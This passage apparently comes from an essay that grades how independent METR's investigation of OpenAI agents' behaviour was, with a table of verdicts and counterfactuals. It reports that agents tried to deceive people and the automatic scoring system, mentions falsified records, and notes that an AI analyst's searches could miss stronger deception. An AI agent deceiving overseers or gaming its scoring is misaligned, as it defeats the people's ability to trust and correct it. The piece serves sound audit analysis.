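METR's timeline records comments only from OpenAI. The family at Tragadero Grande had a chance to check a draft, but the timeline lists no such chance for Hugging Face, the victim. METR did use Hugging Face's public account of the attack.

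The report appeared on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement and at the same time as OpenAI's own account. OpenAI had read METR's drafts and drew on them for its account, which METR did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

Comments under the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised OpenAI, not METR, for "extremely restrictive terms". They called for access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The criticism is fair about scope and redaction but less fair about evidence, because OpenAI handed over more than a thousand unredacted records while its own investigation was still under way.

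#### The verdict

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Unmet | OpenAI dealt with METR directly |
| Fee | Met | There was no fee, and METR disclosed the value of the credits |
| Future access | Unmet | OpenAI can refuse next time, and concern about future invitations affected METR's choices |
| Questions | Unmet | The agreement put everything beyond the seven questions out of scope |
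| Exclusions | Partly met | METR listed them prominently, but gave reasons for few of them |
| Timing | Unknown | METR started while OpenAI was still investigating, but named no decision that waited for its findings |
| Evidence | Partly met | METR had nearly complete records of the agents' behaviour, but relied on OpenAI for facts about the main model |
| Expiry | Met | The report names the dates and models, and a finding about a past event does not lapse when the system changes |
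| Text and date | Partly met | METR stands by its conclusions, but OpenAI could remove evidence and the two published together |
| Changes | Partly met | METR described the redactions and rounds of comment, but no outsider compared the drafts |
| Follow-through | Unknown | The fixes were out of scope, so METR could not judge them |

Despite the unmet conditions, readers have good reason to believe the main findings. They embarrassed OpenAI, which had no obvious interest in exaggerating them, and METR showed how it had checked its data. The more reassuring findings call for more caution. METR found only relatively weak examples of agents trying to deceive people rather than the automatic scoring system. That may be correct, but a lenient AI analyst could have missed stronger examples, and METR says its searches can't rule them out.

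#### If one fact changed

If OpenAI had not invited METR back after the first visit, the audit would not have met the condition on evidence. The report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity, and METR would not have known about the falsified records. METR had already warned in its first draft that the data might be incomplete, but readers would not have known what was missing.

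If an independent body had chosen METR, the audit would have met the selection condition, but the other verdicts would be the same. OpenAI would still have set the dates, agreed on the questions and controlled the non-public evidence.

If OpenAI had the right to veto the whole report, the verdict on text and date would drop to unmet. The veto would do little to weaken this report, which was critical and was published anyway. It would matter much more for a series of reports, because readers would see only the ones OpenAI was willing to release.

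Suppose instead that OpenAI cited the investigation as evidence that its agents are now under control. None of the verdicts would change, but the investigation would not support that claim, because METR did not examine the safeguards or the planned fixes.
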